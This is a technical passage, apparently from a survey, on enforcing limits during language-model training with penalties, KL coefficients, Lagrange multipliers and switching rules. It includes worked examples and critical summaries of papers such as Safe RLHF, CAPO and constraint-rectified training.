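A limit of zero violations shows why strict feasibility matters, because no model can have fewer than zero. Suppose the gain from a violation rate v is √v, so returns diminish everywhere. With penalty weight λ, the penalised score √v − λv is highest at v = 1/(4λ²), which is positive for every finite λ. Raising the weight therefore reduces violations but never eliminates them. The exact consistency rule of Pres and colleagues, E[φ] = 0, has no strictly feasible model for the same reason.

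### Finding the weight

Even in a convex problem, the right penalty weight is the slope of the trade-off curve at the limit, meaning how much task performance would improve there per unit of additional violation. Finding this weight by trial and error can require repeated training. In an experiment by Ramirez and colleagues, a classifier had to end up with at least half its parameters at zero, and it took seven complete training runs to find a weight that came within one percentage point of that target.

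In another experiment, Ramirez and colleagues required a small classifier to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or below, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They then let training adjust the weight according to the violation, which requires choosing a step size instead of a weight. Fifteen of the same 20 values worked as step sizes. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked. But each run took about five seconds, and a developer fine-tuning a large language model can try far fewer values.

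A weight that works may also stop working when the training setup changes. If the developer rescales task scores from 0–1 to 0–100, the weight must grow a hundredfold to have the same effect. New training data can change the slope of the curve, and adding a second constraint can change the right weight for the first.

### The KL coefficient is a price

The most common stability penalty in language-model training works like this too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises

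E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(new ‖ reference),

where r is the reward and β is a fixed coefficient. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, follow common usage in calling this "KL-constrained" reward maximisation, but the formula contains no limit on the divergence. The coefficient sets a price of β units of reward for each nat of drift, and the model can drift as far as the reward will pay for. A budget would instead be a condition such as KL(new ‖ reference) ≤ 0.1.

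For a given prompt, the distribution that maximises the penalised objective has a known form:

new(y | x) ∝ reference(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ).

Only the ratio of reward to coefficient matters. The following invented cases have two possible answers, one that earns the reward and one that earns nothing:

| Reference probability of the rewarded answer | Reward | β | New probability | KL(new ‖ reference) |
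|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.328 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.111 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.027 | 0.010 |

Doubling the reward nearly triples the drift unless β doubles as well. With the reward and β both at 1, the drift on the prompt where the reference was evenly split is more than ten times the drift on the prompt where it almost never gave the rewarded answer. A developer who reuses a β from an earlier project therefore has little idea how much drift it will allow.

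KL divergence is otherwise a favourable case for penalties. The problem is convex over all possible distributions, and the reference model is strictly feasible under any positive budget. Whenever the budget restricts training, some β therefore gives the same solution as the budget, but the developer doesn't know which β. Lee and colleagues find that copying β from one method to another can be misleading even when both use the same rewards. Their model is trained for several preferences at once, so each reward counts for only part of its weight on average. To the extent that the model ignores the preference stated in the prompt, β would have to be divided by the number of rewards to match the drift of models trained on one reward each. Their training setup lists a coefficient of 0.2 and a target divergence of 3 as separate settings.

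Limiting the size of each update does not limit total drift either. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms keep the new model close to the one from the previous step, which makes training smoother, but the previous model also changes as training proceeds. Suppose the probability of refusing a dangerous request falls from 0.9 to 0.1 in 16 updates of 0.05 each. Each update diverges from the previous model by at most 0.013 nats, and the 16 divergences add up to only about 0.11, but the final model's divergence from the original reference model is 1.76. A limit on total drift has to compare each model with the frozen reference, which is why the algorithm of Li, Ju and Shroff has one KL term for the reference and another for the previous step.

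### Fixed and adaptive weights compared

*CAPO* (Dong, Pryzant and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed and adaptive weights on agents that handle customer-service requests for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The method optimises the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) without changing the model's parameters. Another language model rewrites the prompt, and the search keeps the versions that score best. The score rewards completed tasks and penalises transfers to human staff, unnecessary tool calls and long prompts, each of which has its own limit. CAPO raises the weight on a penalty while the best prompts exceed its limit and lowers the weight when they are well within it.

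CAPO met every limit in all six combinations of model and domain, with GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 as the agents. APO and GEPA, two earlier methods run here with every weight fixed at 1, each did so in one combination, as did the original prompt.

The evidence for adaptive weights is weaker than this count makes it look. A variant of CAPO that also adapted its weights, but used a different method to choose which prompts to rewrite, met all the limits in only three of the six cases. The fixed weights were set to 1 without tuning, so better-chosen fixed weights might have done well. The tests were also small, with 20 airline tasks and 40 in each of the other domains. In one airline result counted as a success, the agent made 104.9% more tool calls than the reference solution, just under the limit of 105%, but the standard error was about 9 percentage points.

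The paper also tests Agent-GRPO, a baseline closer to fine-tuning that trains the agent's own parameters by reinforcement learning, with either a loose or a strict set of fixed penalties. With Qwen3-8B, it met every limit in two of six runs. On the retail tasks, the loose penalties gave 25% accuracy but 109% excess tool calls, against a limit of 60%. The strict penalties cut the excess to 2%, but accuracy fell to 2.5%. This is much like the choice between C and A, although testing only two settings doesn't rule out that a weight in between would have worked.

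With the larger Qwen3-32B, all six runs met the limits, so fixed penalties can be enough, but some runs stayed much further within the limits than necessary. Under the strict penalties, the airline agent kept well within its limits but completed none of its tasks. A version of CAPO with a trained rewriter met every limit at both model sizes, and in each domain its best accuracy matched or beat that of any Agent-GRPO run that met the limits. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty weights, because CAPO edited prompts while Agent-GRPO changed the model.

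Adaptive weights also needed tuning. Dong and colleagues tried four adjustment speeds, and only one met the limits in both the airline and telecoms domains. Ramirez and colleagues report a higher success rate, 15 out of 20, for their small classifier.

### Four strengths of enforcement

Replacing a fixed weight with an adaptive one puts the limit back into the training problem, but it doesn't guarantee that the final model meets it. If no prompt meets the thresholds, for instance, CAPO still returns the one with the highest score. Papers use the word "hard" for at least four kinds of enforcement:

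| Enforcement | What it provides | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Met on average at convergence | Average violations at or below the limit once training has settled | Training may never settle, and individual prompts can be far over the limit |
| Kept at every step | A feasible model after each update, given a feasible start | The update may rely on a rough estimate of the constraint |
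| Guaranteed by construction | No parameter values that break the limit | The guarantee may cover only a narrow kind of behaviour |
| Checked by rejection | No release of a model that fails a test | The test may miss failures, or every model may fail it |

Adaptive multipliers are normally designed to meet the limit on average at convergence. The model can break the limit for much of the training run while the weight adjusts, which may not matter if nobody uses the intermediate models.

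Keeping the model within the limit at every step requires a method such as projection, which moves the model after each update to the nearest one that satisfies the limit. Projection can be exact if the set of allowed models has a simple shape, as it does when the limit is a cap on the size of the weights. The set of networks that still refuse every dangerous request has no such shape, so a language-model method described as staying within it probably uses an approximation.

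A guarantee by construction comes from the design of the system. If a program returns stored answers to 1,000 protected questions and sends everything else to the model, fine-tuning cannot change those 1,000 answers. But a reworded question would go to the model. Ramirez and colleagues recommend building the requirement into the system where the problem's structure allows it. Where it does not, they recommend gradient-based methods, such as adaptive multipliers, for large networks.

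Rejection works with any training method, so a developer can combine it with a fixed penalty. In the A, B and C example, the penalty produces either A or C, and a test with a 5% limit rejects C. The developer releases A, which satisfies the limit, but loses the 4 points that B would have gained.

### When a soft penalty is the better choice

Fixed penalties remain common largely because they are simple. They need one loss function and a standard optimiser, with no second set of updates that might oscillate. This simplicity mostly saves engineering effort, since adapting the weights added only about 2–5% to the running time in the two cases Ramirez and colleagues timed.

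A penalty may also describe the developer's goal better than a limit. If a company spends a known amount on correcting each changed answer, that amount is the right weight, and adding a threshold could only make the choice of model worse. The threshold is often a round number that nobody can justify. A model with 5.1% violations and a gain of 10 points would fail a 5% limit, though the developer might reasonably want to keep it.

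Fixed penalties also tend to do less harm when the limit can't be met. Dong and colleagues tightened the airline agent's limit on excess tool calls from 100% to 50%, which no prompt in the search could meet. The weight on that constraint rose to its maximum of 10. Excess tool calls on the test tasks were 92%, up from 80% under the looser limit, and transfers to human staff rose from 20 to 95 per 100 conversations. A moderate fixed weight would not have met the limit either, but it would not have kept prioritizing one constraint more and more at the expense of the others. An adaptive method needs a cap on its weights or a stopping rule, and the developer has to treat a weight that keeps growing as a sign that the limit may be infeasible.

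## Lagrange multipliers: penalties that adjust until the limit is met

The adaptive weights in the previous section are Lagrange multipliers, and a primal-dual method alternates between updating the model and updating the multipliers. In reinforcement learning, this method adjusts λ by a rule instead of relying on a guessed value, but the rule introduces new problems.

### The Lagrangian

Li, Ju and Shroff consider a developer who wants to trade off some goals and enforce others. Each goal to be traded off has a reward Rₖ(x, y), which scores answer y to prompt x, and a fixed weight wₖ. Each goal to be enforced has a reward Rⱼ(x, y) with the threshold already subtracted, so the model meets the requirement when Rⱼ averages at least zero. The problem is then

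maximise E[ Σₖ wₖRₖ(x, y) ] − β · KL(new ‖ reference), subject to E[ Rⱼ(x, y) ] ≥ 0 for every j.

A stability limit fits this form. To limit changes to 4% of old answers, a developer can set Rⱼ to 0.04 when the new answer matches the reference model's and to −0.96 when it doesn't. The average of Rⱼ is then 0.04 minus the share of changed answers. The KL term still has a fixed coefficient, so it penalizes drift without capping it.

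The Lagrangian moves the requirements into the objective, with a multiplier λⱼ ≥ 0 on each:

S_λ(x, y) = Σₖ wₖRₖ(x, y) + Σⱼ λⱼRⱼ(x, y)

L(model, λ) = E[ S_λ(x, y) ] − β · KL(new ‖ reference).

If a model breaks requirement j, the average of Rⱼ is negative, and raising λⱼ lowers L without limit. If a model meets every requirement, no choice of multipliers can bring L below the original objective. Solving the constrained problem therefore means finding the model whose L is highest when the multipliers are chosen to make L as low as possible for that model.

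Primal-dual methods approach this in rounds of two steps:

1. **Model update.** With the multipliers fixed, the model answers a batch of prompts. The training program scores each answer with every reward, combines the scores into S_λ, and takes an ordinary reinforcement-learning step toward the answers with high totals.
2. **Multiplier update.** The program averages Rⱼ over answers from the updated model and sets λⱼ to max(0, λⱼ − η · average of Rⱼ), where η is a step size.

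With the limit at 4%, if the model changes 7% of old answers, the average of Rⱼ is −0.03, so the multiplier rises by 0.03η. If the model changes only 2%, the multiplier falls by 0.02η, but never below zero.

For fixed multipliers, the best distribution over answers has the same form as the KL-penalised solution in the previous section, with S_λ as the reward:

new(y | x) = reference(y | x) · exp( S_λ(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

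where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

### A limit of 40% on one prompt

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and β is 1. One answer has a reward of 1 but counts as a violation, and the other has a reward of 0. Without a limit, the best model gives the violating answer with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%.

Now suppose the developer allows violations at most 40% of the time. The required reward Rⱼ is −0.6 for the violating answer and 0.4 for the other, so their totals are 1 − 0.6λ and 0.4λ. These differ by 1 − λ, which makes the odds of the violating answer e^(1−λ). At the 40% limit, the odds are 0.4/0.6, so λ = 1 + ln 1.5, or about 1.41. λ is also the rate at which the objective rises as the limit loosens, so loosening it by one percentage point would raise the objective by about 0.014.

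The reference model already breaks the limit, so training has to push the violating answer below its original probability. This requires a multiplier larger than the reward of 1. If the limit were 80%, the unconstrained model would satisfy it and the multiplier would stay at zero.

The two-step procedure finds this value without the algebra. In the following run, η is 2 and the model reaches its best distribution in every round:

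| Round | Multiplier | Probability of the violating answer | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 33 points |
| 2 | 0.66 | 58% | 18 points |
| 3 | 1.03 | 49% | 9 points |
| 4 | 1.21 | 45% | 5 points |
| 5 | 1.31 | 42% | 2 points |

The model exceeds the limit in every round shown, but by less each time. A developer who stopped after round 3 would have a model well over the limit, even though the method was working as intended.

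### Limits on countable behaviour

Reinforcement learning can limit the failure rate directly, without the smooth surrogate that chance constraints needed. They needed it because a count of failures gives no gradient when training works directly on the model's probabilities. Reinforcement learning requires only a score for each sampled answer, which can be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The average score is then the share of answers that pass, so a constraint on that average limits the failure rate.

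Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *ConstrainedSQL*, used this method to train models that translate questions into SQL, the standard database query language. A query earned a reward of 1 if it returned the correct result. Five other conditions, including correct formatting and a query that runs, each had to hold in at least 95% of responses. They updated the models with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards.

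Chen and colleagues mainly compared their constrained models with SQL-R1, which combines several hand-designed rewards. With 3-billion-parameter models, the constrained version scored 82.0% on the development set of Spider, a database-question benchmark, against 79.3% for SQL-R1 in their rerun. On the harder BIRD benchmark, the scores were 55.0% and 51.3%. At 7 billion parameters, the constrained model again beat the rerun on BIRD, 61.9% to 60.9%, but fell short of SQL-R1's published 63.1%. These scores measure accuracy and do not show how often each trained model met the five limits on the test questions.

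### Safe RLHF and the average cost

Most later work on language models builds on the method in *Safe RLHF* (2023). *Safe RLHF* collects two sets of human comparisons. In one, people pick the more helpful of two answers, and in the other, they pick the more harmful. One model is trained to predict helpfulness (the reward), and another to predict harm (the cost). The language model is then trained to maximize reward − λ · cost with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits the size of each update, while λ is adjusted according to the average cost.

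*Safe RLHF* compared the adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100). The two lowest and three highest favoured one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but improved the model less than the adaptive multiplier. This is reasonable evidence for adapting the weight, although it doesn't rule out a good fixed weight between 2 and 5.

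However, the limit applies only to the average cost, so very safe answers can offset very harmful ones. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) first write the safety problem as a limit on every possible response to every prompt. They then limit only the average, as earlier work did, because the original problem is too hard to solve with a neural network.

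Later methods change different parts of this design. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces the condition on average cost with a high-confidence safety guarantee, because Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the base model's weights frozen and trades off reward against cost while the model generates text.

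### Finding the multiplier before training

Because the closed-form solution gives the best model for each λ, a developer can calculate, without training that model, how much it would violate the limit. One-shot dualisation, a method from 2024, uses this calculation to find the best multiplier, then trains the language model once with that multiplier fixed.

The calculation uses the dual function D(λ), the highest value of L that any distribution can reach at a given λ. Under KL regularisation it has a simple form:

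D(λ) = β · E[ log Z(x) ].

Here Z(x) is the average of exp(S_λ(x, y)/β) over the reference model's answers, so a developer can estimate it by sampling and scoring those answers. Estimating Z(x) may be harder when β is small, because a few rare, high-scoring answers can then dominate the average. D is convex, so simple methods can find its minimum, which is at the multiplier that makes the best distribution meet the limit exactly. In the 40% example, D is 0.620 at λ = 0, 0.400 at λ = 1, 0.380 at λ = 1.41 and 0.420 at λ = 2.

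The shortcut assumes that training will produce the distribution in the formula. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They train the model, measure how far it is from the limit, adjust the multiplier and repeat. They call this multi-shot alignment and start from the one-shot multiplier.

They worked with a 7-billion-parameter model and PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset of questions with paired answers that people had labelled for helpfulness and safety. For each multiplier update, they sampled 600 prompts and generated 64 responses to each. They set seven limits, requiring the average safety score to exceed the reference model's by at least 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 points.

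The one-shot models tended to fall short of the smaller targets and overshoot the larger ones. The multi-shot models came closer to the target throughout and were more helpful at the same level of safety. Zhang and colleagues measured safety and helpfulness with the same scoring models they used in training, so the result mainly shows that they could control those scores. They also ran a separate evaluation with a GPT model as the judge.

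One of the multi-shot runs shows how coarse the control can be. The target for safety improvement was 9, and the results over four rounds were 5.38, 11.30, 11.72 and 11.42. The final model exceeded the target by 2.4 points, while the gain in helpfulness fell from 11.40 to 6.88 over the same rounds. The multiplier λ stayed between about 0.81 and 0.84, so the extra rounds of training may have mattered more than the changes in λ.

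### Using preference data directly

Safe RLHF has to train three models: the reward model, the cost model and the language model. Du and colleagues reduce this to two by adapting direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model.

DPO reads the KL-regularised solution backwards. If a model is optimal for some reward r, then

r(x, y) = β · log( new(y | x) / reference(y | x) ) + a constant for each prompt.

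The language model's probabilities therefore imply a reward. Under the usual model of human comparisons, the probability that people prefer answer y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The constant cancels in the subtraction, and DPO adjusts the language model until its implied rewards fit the recorded choices.

With a safety limit, the model should be optimal for r − λc, where c is the cost. But people compared answers for helpfulness and harm separately, so no data shows their choices under r − λc. Du and colleagues solve this in two stages. They first train a model on the helpfulness comparisons alone. Write m_r(y) for that model's implied reward and m(y) for the implied reward of the model in training. Since m_r corresponds to r and m to r − λc,

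c(x, y) = ( m_r(y) − m(y) ) / λ,

again up to a constant that cancels in comparisons. Training then adjusts m until these implied costs fit the harm comparisons. In effect, the new model lowers the probability of a harmful answer relative to the helpful model, and a larger λ calls for a larger reduction. The formula divides by λ, so it can't handle the case where the limit isn't binding and the multiplier falls to zero.

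In theory, the method updates λ after each round of training. People judge several times whether each answer sampled from the current model is safe, and their judgements are used to estimate the average cost. In practice, Du and colleagues found this too expensive. Most of the versions they tested fix λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4, so they are penalty methods despite the name. Only PD-DPO-adaLag adapts λ. It starts from the model trained at λ = 2 and uses an existing cost model instead of human judgements.

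They compared these versions with other safety-trained models on the PKU-SafeRLHF test set and on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, their models had the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness scores. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the adaptive version clearly improved on its λ = 2 starting point after less than an hour of further training, but Beaver-v3, a model trained with Safe RLHF, did better than all of theirs. The scores came from reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF, which may have favoured Beaver-v3. The two-model method mainly saves memory, since almost all of its experiments ran on a single GPU.

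### Room to spare

All these methods rely on Slater's condition, and the amount of room to spare matters because it bounds the multiplier. If a strictly feasible model beats the limit by a margin s, then the right multiplier is at most

( best objective within the limit − objective of that model ) / s.

Du and colleagues use a bound of this kind to cap λ during training. They argue that a suitable model should exist, since a model could refuse harmful questions by giving up some helpfulness. But they don't calculate the bound for their experiments. Instead, they tune it like any other setting.

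As the margin shrinks, the multiplier can grow very large. In the two-answer example, a 10% limit needs a multiplier of 3.20, a 1% limit needs 5.60 and a 0.1% limit needs 7.91.

For limits on change, the reference model is usually strictly feasible. But it may not be if the developer compares sampled answers, because two answers sampled from the reference model can differ more often than the limit allows.

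### From distributions to networks

When the optimisation is over all possible distributions, Slater's condition (strict feasibility) ensures that minimising D(λ) gives the multiplier for the best model within the limit. This guarantee does not extend to optimisation over a network's parameters. D(λ) is still convex in λ, but its minimum can be higher than the best objective value any feasible model achieves. The difference between these two values is the duality gap.

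Models A, B and C from the previous section, with gains of 0, 4 and 10 points at 0%, 5% and 10% violations, have such a gap. Under a 5% limit, D(λ) reaches its minimum of 5 at λ = 100, but the best feasible model, B, gains only 4. A primal-dual method would not find B, because it selects C whenever λ is below 100, which raises λ, and A whenever λ is above 100, which lowers λ.

Zhang and colleagues bound this problem with a parametrisation gap, ν. They assume that for every possible distribution over answers, some setting of the network's parameters comes within ν of it on every prompt. They measure closeness both by the total difference in probabilities and by the difference in KL divergence from the reference. The duality gap is then at most

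(M + β + M · Λ) · ν,

where M is the largest size of any reward or constraint score and Λ is the sum of the multipliers for a slightly tightened version of the problem. Chen and colleagues prove essentially the same bound for their SQL models. If the network could represent every distribution, ν would be zero and the gap would disappear.

A trained model can violate the limit even when the duality gap is small, so Zhang and colleagues also bound how far the model's average reward and constraint scores can be from those of the ideal distribution. The bound on the constraint error grows with √ν, so halving the bound requires a network four times closer to the ideal.

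These results explain why a larger and more flexible network should behave more like the theory, but they give a developer little to check. The definition of ν includes every way of assigning answers to prompts, most of which no one would want. A network with a fixed number of parameters may be far from some of these assignments, which would make the bound too large to be useful even when training works well. The bounds also assume that training finds the best parameters for each multiplier.

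### Oscillation and the last checkpoint

Even when the right multiplier exists, the updates may not converge to it. In the two-answer example, raising the step size from 2 to 10 makes the multiplier overshoot. It jumps from 0 to 3.31, falls to 0.21, and soon alternates between about 3.11 and 0.19. The model alternates with it, giving the violating answer 11% of the time in one round and 69% in the next.

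The two rates average 40%, exactly the limit, so this run would satisfy a guarantee about the average. But the last checkpoint's violation rate is either 11% or 69%, depending on whether training stopped after an even or an odd round. Du and colleagues also prove a guarantee about the average, since theirs applies to a checkpoint drawn at random from all the rounds.

A smaller step size solves the problem in this example, but Li, Ju and Shroff describe a simpler one where it doesn't. Take the product x · y, where one update changes x to raise the product and the other changes y to lower it. Here x stands for the model and y for the multiplier, and the solution is x = y = 0. With step size α, the updates are

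x ← x + αy and y ← y − αx,

with both using the old values. Each update multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + α²). This number is greater than 1 for every α, so the points spiral outward however small the steps are.

Starting from x = 1 and y = 0 with α = 0.1, the point completes a full turn in 63 steps and ends up 1.37 from the solution, while the average of the points along the way is only 0.06 from it. After 1,000 steps the current point is about 145 away, and the average has begun to drift too. Guarantees for the average therefore depend on steps that are small relative to the length of the run. If the update to y uses the new value of x instead of the old one, the points no longer spiral outward but keep circling without converging.

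Language-model training is less extreme, because the KL penalty pulls the model back toward the reference and damps the rotation. Li, Ju and Shroff also give a two-answer example with a small KL coefficient of 0.05, in which plain updates with a step size of 0.6 failed to converge. Direct calculation shows that simultaneous plain updates starting near the solution do converge in this example if the multiplier's step size is below about 0.24. The example therefore shows that plain methods are sensitive to their settings, not that they cannot work.

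### Ways to damp the oscillation

In a plain primal-dual method, the multiplier is a running total of past violations, except that it cannot fall below zero. It keeps rising until the model is back within the limit, and by then it may be much too high. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this lag as the root cause of oscillation. The paper is about reinforcement learning in general, not language models, but both use the same update rule.

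**Optimistic updates** use a prediction of the next gradient. If gₜ is the current gradient and gₜ₋₁ the previous one, the method moves along 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁, which is what the next gradient would be if the latest change repeated. In the x · y example with α = 0.1, the distance from the solution then shrinks by about 0.5% per step instead of growing by about 0.5%.

Li, Ju and Shroff prove that a method of this kind converges at its last checkpoint, not just on average, when training can choose any distribution. For a network, they prove that it converges to a neighbourhood of the best solution. The size of that neighbourhood depends on the errors in each update and on the smallest probability that the reference model gives to any answer. That probability is tiny for long text, so the guarantee may be loose.

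Li, Ju and Shroff's experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They updated the language model with ordinary PPO-style steps and the multiplier with the optimistic gradient. The optimistic version met the safety limit and scored higher on both helpfulness and safety than the plain version, whose safety had deteriorated by the end. But they deliberately chose large step sizes to make the plain method unstable. The experiment therefore shows that the optimistic gradient helps in that situation, but doesn't establish how it compares with a well-tuned plain method.

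**PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control** comes from engineering, where it keeps quantities such as temperature near a target. The integral part is the running total of violations. PID control adds a proportional part, which responds to the current violation, and a derivative part, which responds to how quickly the violation is changing, so λ can start to fall before the model is back within the limit. Zhang, Yang and colleagues note that PID control adds settings to tune, has no theoretical guarantee, and often does no better than plain updates in practice.

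**Augmented Lagrangians** add a penalty on the square of the violation. If v is the excess over the limit, the objective for a binding limit becomes

J − λv − (ρ/2)v²,

and after each model update the multiplier becomes max(0, λ + ρv). The squared term acts at once, without waiting for the multiplier to build up. With ρ = 10, the two-answer example settles quickly at the same step size that made the plain method alternate:

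| Round | Violations, plain update with step 10 | Violations, augmented with ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% |
| 2 | 9% | 43% |
| 3 | 69% | 41% |
| 4 | 11% | 40% |

The squared term can also fill in the dent in the trade-off curve and so select models that no fixed weight or ordinary multiplier would choose. With ρ = 1,000 and λ = 100, A, B and C score 3.75, 4 and 3.75, so B is selected. B meets the limit exactly, so the multiplier stops changing. This depends on a large enough ρ and on a model update that can find B, and neither is certain with a neural network.

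Zhang, Yang and colleagues apply the augmented Lagrangian to a harder problem, where each state of the environment has its own limit and a neural network outputs the multipliers. They warn that this network can generalise badly, penalising safe states that resemble dangerous ones or removing a penalty that is still needed. They therefore train it to predict each state's updated multiplier instead of adjusting its parameters directly according to the violation. The closest equivalent for a language model would be a separate multiplier for each prompt.

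### A comparison with other weighting schemes

An adaptive multiplier isn't always the best way to set weights. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) compared a Lagrangian primal-dual method with eight other weighting schemes and with their own method, COVER. They trained small models on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity.

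On two 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, accuracy under the Lagrangian method rose and then fell by at least 10 percentage points from its peak. With COVER, accuracy fell 4 points on the base model and 12 on the instruction-tuned one. COVER checks whether the answers that training currently favours also tend to score well on each reward. If this link becomes too weak for one reward, COVER raises that reward's weight, often before performance on it has fallen.

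The final results were closer than you would expect from those drops. On the Qwen2.5 base model, the Lagrangian method ended with 44% accuracy to COVER's 42%, but its responses were three to four times as long. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the Lagrangian method improved all three goals, while COVER had the highest final accuracy of any method, 65%.

These figures come from single runs, so COVER's advantage may be partly luck. When Lu and Jiang averaged three runs on the same Qwen2.5 base model, COVER's smallest drop was 10 points instead of 4. A fall from the peak is also an awkward test of a constrained method. If a developer requires 40% accuracy and the model falls from 50% to 44% while its answers become shorter, the method has met the requirement. To keep the 50%, the developer would have to set the threshold at 50%.

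## Switching objectives, barriers and projected targets

A primal-dual method learns a multiplier as well as a model, and the two can oscillate. A developer can enforce a limit without learning a multiplier by switching the training objective to reducing the violation whenever the model breaks the limit, adding a penalty that gets steeper near the limit, or computing a distribution that meets the limit and training the model toward it.

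### Switching between the goal and the limit

A switching rule checks the constraint before every update. The update optimizes only the task objective if the model is within the limit, and only reduces the violation if it is not. *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2026) traces this strategy to work by Polyak in 1967. Xu, Liang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, adapted it to reinforcement learning with several limits. Their rule switches only when a violation exceeds a small tolerance η, and can start from a model that breaks the limits.

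The ratio of constraint updates to task updates acts as the multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues give a problem in which no fixed weight works: minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5. Starting a little above zero, a switching rule raises x until sin x passes 0.5, then lowers it, then raises it again. With a step size of 0.1, sin x ends up moving between about 0.42 and 0.54. With very small steps, x stays close to the solution, π/6, and the rule makes about 58 constraint updates for every 100 task updates, which matches the correct multiplier of 0.58. The rule keeps x near π/6 by responding to the current violation, without ever calculating the multiplier.

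Xu and colleagues prove that their method converges for policies small enough to store in a table, and that it converges for two-layer networks up to an error that depends on the network's width. The result applies to a model drawn at random from those that passed the check during training, not to the last one. Any model that passed can exceed the limit by at most η plus the error in the estimate. They tested the method on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole and swinging a jointed arm, both far simpler than language-model training. The switching method kept the costs almost exactly at their limits, while a primal-dual method with a tuned step size tended to enforce the limits too strictly or too loosely.

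### Constraint-rectified training

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought*, apply the rule to language models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Constraint-rectified training (CRT) shortens the reasoning subject to

accuracy of the new model ≥ accuracy of the reference model − ε.

The limit is relative because a fixed accuracy target is hard to choose in advance. A target that is too high leaves no room to shorten anything, and one that is too low allows serious losses in accuracy.

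At each step, the new model and the reference model answer the same batch of problems. If the new model's accuracy on the batch is more than ε + η below the reference model's, the update trains only for accuracy. Otherwise, it trains for shorter responses. The training program compares each response's length with the lengths of other responses to the same problem, so a hard problem can still have a longer solution than an easy one.

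In an invented run, the reference model's true accuracy is 85%, ε is 2 points and η is 1 point. The new model's accuracy should therefore stay at or above 83%, and training switches to optimizing accuracy when the accuracy gap between the two models on a batch exceeds 3 points.

| Step | True accuracy of new model | Its batch accuracy | Reference's batch accuracy | Switch below | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
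| 1 | 85% | 86% | 84% | 81% | Shorten |
| 2 | 84% | 81% | 85% | 82% | Train accuracy |
| 3 | 85% | 84% | 86% | 83% | Shorten |
| 4 | 83% | 83% | 85% | 82% | Shorten |
| 5 | 81% | 82% | 84% | 81% | Shorten |
| 6 | 80% | 79% | 85% | 82% | Train accuracy |

Step 2 is a false alarm because the model is within the limit but had an unlucky batch. At step 5 the model is 2 points below the limit, but a lucky batch hides this, so training shortens the reasoning again. With no tolerance, five of the six batches would have triggered accuracy training, including two where the new model was about as good as the reference. With a combined tolerance of 6 points, none would have, and accuracy could have kept falling.

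Larger samples reduce both kinds of error. Wu and colleagues used a batch size of 128 and sampled 16 responses to each problem. If two models are equally good on every problem and average 85%, the gap between their batch accuracies has a standard error of at most 1.1 points. With one response per problem, the standard error could be as high as 4.5 points.

### Results of constraint-rectified training

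Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the training problems of GSM8K and MATH, then tested it on GSM8K and MATH-500. They compared CRT with a primal-dual method and with several earlier ways of shortening reasoning. For one of these, O1-Pruner, they set the penalty coefficient to 1 or 4.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 84.81 | 3,428 |
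| CRT, one stage | 84.52 | 2,550 |
| CRT, two stages | 85.35 | 2,499 |
| Primal-dual | 82.28 | 2,461 |
| O1-Pruner, coefficient 1 | 83.06 | 2,723 |
| O1-Pruner, coefficient 4 | 84.97 | 3,007 |

The headline result, 85.35%, comes from the two-stage version. Once the reasoning stops getting shorter, the second stage swaps the goal and the constraint, maximising accuracy while holding the average length near the level reached in the first stage. The one-stage version is the fairer comparison with the primal-dual method, because both treat accuracy as the constraint throughout. The one-stage version still scores 2.2 points higher, with slightly longer reasoning.

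Nearly all of the primal-dual method's loss in accuracy was on GSM8K, where its score fell from 84.43% to 79.24%. It matched the reference model on MATH-500. The comparison includes only one primal-dual configuration, and the method is sensitive to its step size, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

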